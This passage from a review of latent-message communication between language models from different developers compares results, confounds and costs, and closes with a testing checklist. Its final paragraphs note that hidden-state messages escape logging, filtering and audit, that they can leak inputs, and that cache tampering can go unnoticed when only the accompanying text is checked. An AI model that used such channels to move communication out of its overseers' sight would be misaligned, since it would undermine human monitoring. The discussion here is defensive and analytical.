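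Each model has its own encoder and decoder, trained while the model stays frozen. During training, the model reads a text normally, then receives a message encoding the same text through its image input. Training makes the model's hidden state and next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt match in the two cases. The affine maps are fitted by ridge regression on texts that all the models have encoded. No sender–receiver pair needs joint training, so the system is a hub like the ones described earlier.

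The experiments combined Qwen3-VL-2B, Gemma-3-4B, SmolVLM2-2.2B and LFM2.5-VL-1.6B, each from a different developer. Across six teams and nine tests, latent messages raised accuracy by an average of 6.0 percentage points compared with text, and the teams finished 1.69 times as fast. The largest accuracy gains were 13.3 and 11.1 points, on two programming tests. Accuracy and speed both improved in 36 of the 54 combinations of team and test.

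A variant with weaker supervision gave mixed results. Qwen acted as critic and wrote the final answer, while either Gemma or SmolVLM2 filled the other two roles. With Gemma, latent messages did worse than text on six of nine tests, by as much as 8.3 points on MedQA. Two of the three gains were of one and two questions on AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 questions per test. With SmolVLM2, latent messages did better than text on all nine tests.

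The averages over the nine tests help explain this. With text, the team scored 52.7% with Gemma and 45.2% with SmolVLM2, so the choice of partner mattered. With latent messages, the scores were closer, at 51.7% with Gemma and 53.8% with SmolVLM2. Qwen's answers may therefore have depended little on its partner's latent messages. If so, latent messages helped the team with SmolVLM2 mainly by replacing text that would have made Qwen's answers worse.

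Liu and colleagues showed that the channel carries information. On new texts, they compared the receiver's predictions with those it makes after reading the text itself. The predictions were closer when the receiver got the correct message than when it got the message for another text. This control measures how well the message reproduces the effect of reading a text. Swapping messages in the same way during the reasoning tests would show whether the 6-point gain depends on what the partner sends.

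### A preregistered injection test

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, set the success criteria before running each test. In the first test, which measured retrieval, a small neural network translated hidden states from the middle of one model to the middle of another. A translated state counted as correct if, among 20 candidates, it was closest to the second model's own state for the same question. Guessing would be right 5% of the time.

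In the second test, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the translated state into the receiver, gave it only the prompt "Answer:" as text, and had it generate up to 25 tokens. The receiver's representation of this output had to be closest to its representation of the original question, again out of 20 candidates. The control used the translated state of a different question. Each pair had 30 trials, from ten questions with three random seeds each.

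| Sender → receiver | Retrieval (%) | Output matches, correct state (%) | Output matches, wrong state (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 45 | 23.3 | 0 |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 50 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 45 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2-0.5B → FLAN-T5 | 5 | Not tested | Not tested |

Retrieval worked for three pairs, but only one changed the receiver's output as predicted. The p-value for that pair was 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs. Even this may overstate the evidence, because the calculation treats the 30 trials as independent although each question appears three times. The seven successes could come from as few as three questions.

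The successful outputs usually didn't answer the question. At best, the translated state conveyed the general subject. Given the state for "What is the square of 9?", the receiver wrote about the area of a triangle. For a question about a bicycle's wheels, it wrote about the number of legs animals have.

The failures with Mistral have several possible explanations, and Cárdenas Piepereit doesn't choose between them. Mistral was the larger receiver and had no instruction tuning, the middle layer may have been the wrong place to insert the state, and Mistral ran at reduced numerical precision. Phi-3-mini also ran at reduced precision, so precision alone can't be the cause. The models had at most seven billion parameters, and the retrieval test had only 20 questions. The results are still useful because they include a mismatched message and show that good retrieval doesn't guarantee an effect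 on the output.

### Does training on the tasks explain the difference?

The successful studies trained or tuned much more than the unsuccessful ones, but they also sent more data. Zhang and Xin and Cárdenas Piepereit fitted their translators only to match vectors. Chen and colleagues trained theirs through the receiver, on the kind of problem they later tested. A cache for a typical question in their experiments holds about 14 million numbers, while a single hidden state holds a few thousand. Chen and colleagues also found that a receiver needs most of the cache if it hasn't seen the question, so it isn't surprising that one vector at one position conveyed only a general subject.

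Training on the tasks explains part of the success. The best evidence is an experiment with three agents, in which two senders each read one document without knowing what question would follow, and a receiver then had to answer a question that required both documents. With Qwen3-8B as the sender and Qwen3-4B as the receiver, the receiver answered exactly in 56.0% of cases when it got the translated caches, compared with 35.9% when it got all the documents as text.

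The senders' caches can't contain more evidence than the documents they were computed from. The senders could add some background knowledge, but hardly enough for a gain of 20 points. But the adapter had trained for 5,000 steps on about 20,000 examples of this task, while the receiver that read the text had no such training. Exact-match scoring also rewards a model for learning the expected form of the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that the way the evidence is represented matters, but to show this they would need to give the text receiver the same training.

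A trained adapter can act like a soft prompt, making the receiver better at a type of task regardless of what the sender sends. This would explain why the sender's identity matters little when the question is visible, and why the advantage over text shrinks or disappears on new tasks.

An adapter's training on the task can't explain all of these results. Qwen's 65% on hidden GSM8K problems requires real transmission, because an adapter that merely prepared it for school mathematics couldn't convey which problem to solve. The Vision Wormhole is another partial exception, because its encoders and decoders learn to reproduce the effect of a text rather than to solve a task, although its gains may not depend on the messages. Together, the studies suggest that content can pass between models from different developers if the channel is wide and the adapter has been trained through the receiver.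 They don't show that latent messages work better than text on tasks the adapter hasn't seen.

### A checklist for claims about latent messages

None of these studies passes all of the following tests:

1. Compare with text at equal computation and equal training. If an adapter trains on 10,000 solved problems, train the text receiver on them too, for example with a soft prompt. Tell the sender to include everything that the receiver can't see, and report how the receiver does alone.
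2. Send the message for a different example. If accuracy doesn't fall, the receiver isn't using the content. The wrong message should come from the same task and go through the same adapter, so that it differs only in content. Random noise is no substitute, because it can damage the receiver.
3. Hide the source input from the receiver. Use problems whose answers are hard to guess, and compare with simply forwarding the input as text.
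4. Test on tasks that played no part in training or in the choice of settings. Peng and colleagues, for example, chose the message length and the 30% adjustment on MedQA and then used them everywhere, so the other tests are the fairer ones.
5. Test on models that the adapter hasn't seen. Liu recommends separating adapters that have memorised one pair from methods that carry over to new pairs, tasks and text lengths. For a hub, this means adding a new model with everything else frozen and testing it with every existing partner.

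The test sets also need to be large enough to detect small gains. With 30 questions, one answer changes the score by 3.3 points, more than many of the gains these studies report. Repeated runs on the same questions measure the randomness of the model's answers but don't replace additional questions.

### What two companies would have to agree on

For models from two companies to exchange latent messages, the sender's company would have to share its model's internal vectors, and the receiver's company would have to let outside vectors into its model's computation. Both were possible in the studies described here because they used models with published weights.

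Commercial chat interfaces probably don't offer either kind of access, though this is an inference, because the papers don't document what commercial services allow. These interfaces return text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens, and keep hidden states and caches on their own servers. The embeddings that some vendors sell are meant for search and classification, and a chat model wouldn't normally accept them as input. Uploading an image wouldn't be enough for the Vision Wormhole either, because its message replaces the vectors computed from an image, not the pixels.

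Even with access on both sides, the companies would still have to agree on many details, including the layers, the token positions, the numerical precision, and who trains and hosts the adapter. Liu recommends that research papers report most of these details and an exact identifier for each model version. A contract between companies would need to specify the same information. Some pairs of models may not work at all. Five of nine candidates failed the screening for the Universal Activation Bus, and in Gorbett and Jana's experiments, stitched models from different developers wrote coherent text mainly when their tokenizers split text in similar ways.

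Any update to either model can make the adapter inaccurate, and a newly pretrained model needs a new adapter. With Chen and colleagues' method, refitting takes 32,000 training steps for each partner and direction. With the Vision Wormhole, replacing a model requires a new encoder, a new decoder and two new affine maps, provided that model doesn't define the common space.

Size matters too. The caches in Chen and colleagues' tests took 27–30 megabytes per question, compared with 3–4 kilobytes for a text message. Liu gives the condition for saving time:

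time saved > setup time + message size / bandwidth + translation time + insertion time

At 100 megabits per second, sending a 27-megabyte cache takes a little over two seconds. That is still faster than waiting for the sender to write 1,000 tokens, if writing them would take 20 seconds. But the cache grows by about 150 kilobytes for every token the sender reads. The cache for a 10,000-token document would be about 1.5 gigabytes and take two minutes to send, while the document itself would arrive almost at once.

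Latent messages are also harder to check than text, which a company can log, filter and show to an auditor. Cárdenas Piepereit warns that internal vectors bypass such controls even if nobody intends this. The vectors may also reveal more of the sender's input than a written answer would, since Jha and colleagues were able to recover content from stored embeddings.

Liu cites evidence that checking only the accompanying text can miss tampering with a cache, and recommends treating messages from another organisation as untrusted data. One precaution is to send each message with a short readable statement and a cryptographic check that the vectors haven't changed. The check detects tampering in transit, but not a harmful message from the legitimate sender. The receiver should also be able to use text instead if the vectors are missing or damaged.

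Most of these obstacles are smaller for a single organisation that runs open models from several developers on its own hardware. It can read and modify the models, decide when to update them and move caches over fast internal connections. It still has to train and test the adapters.
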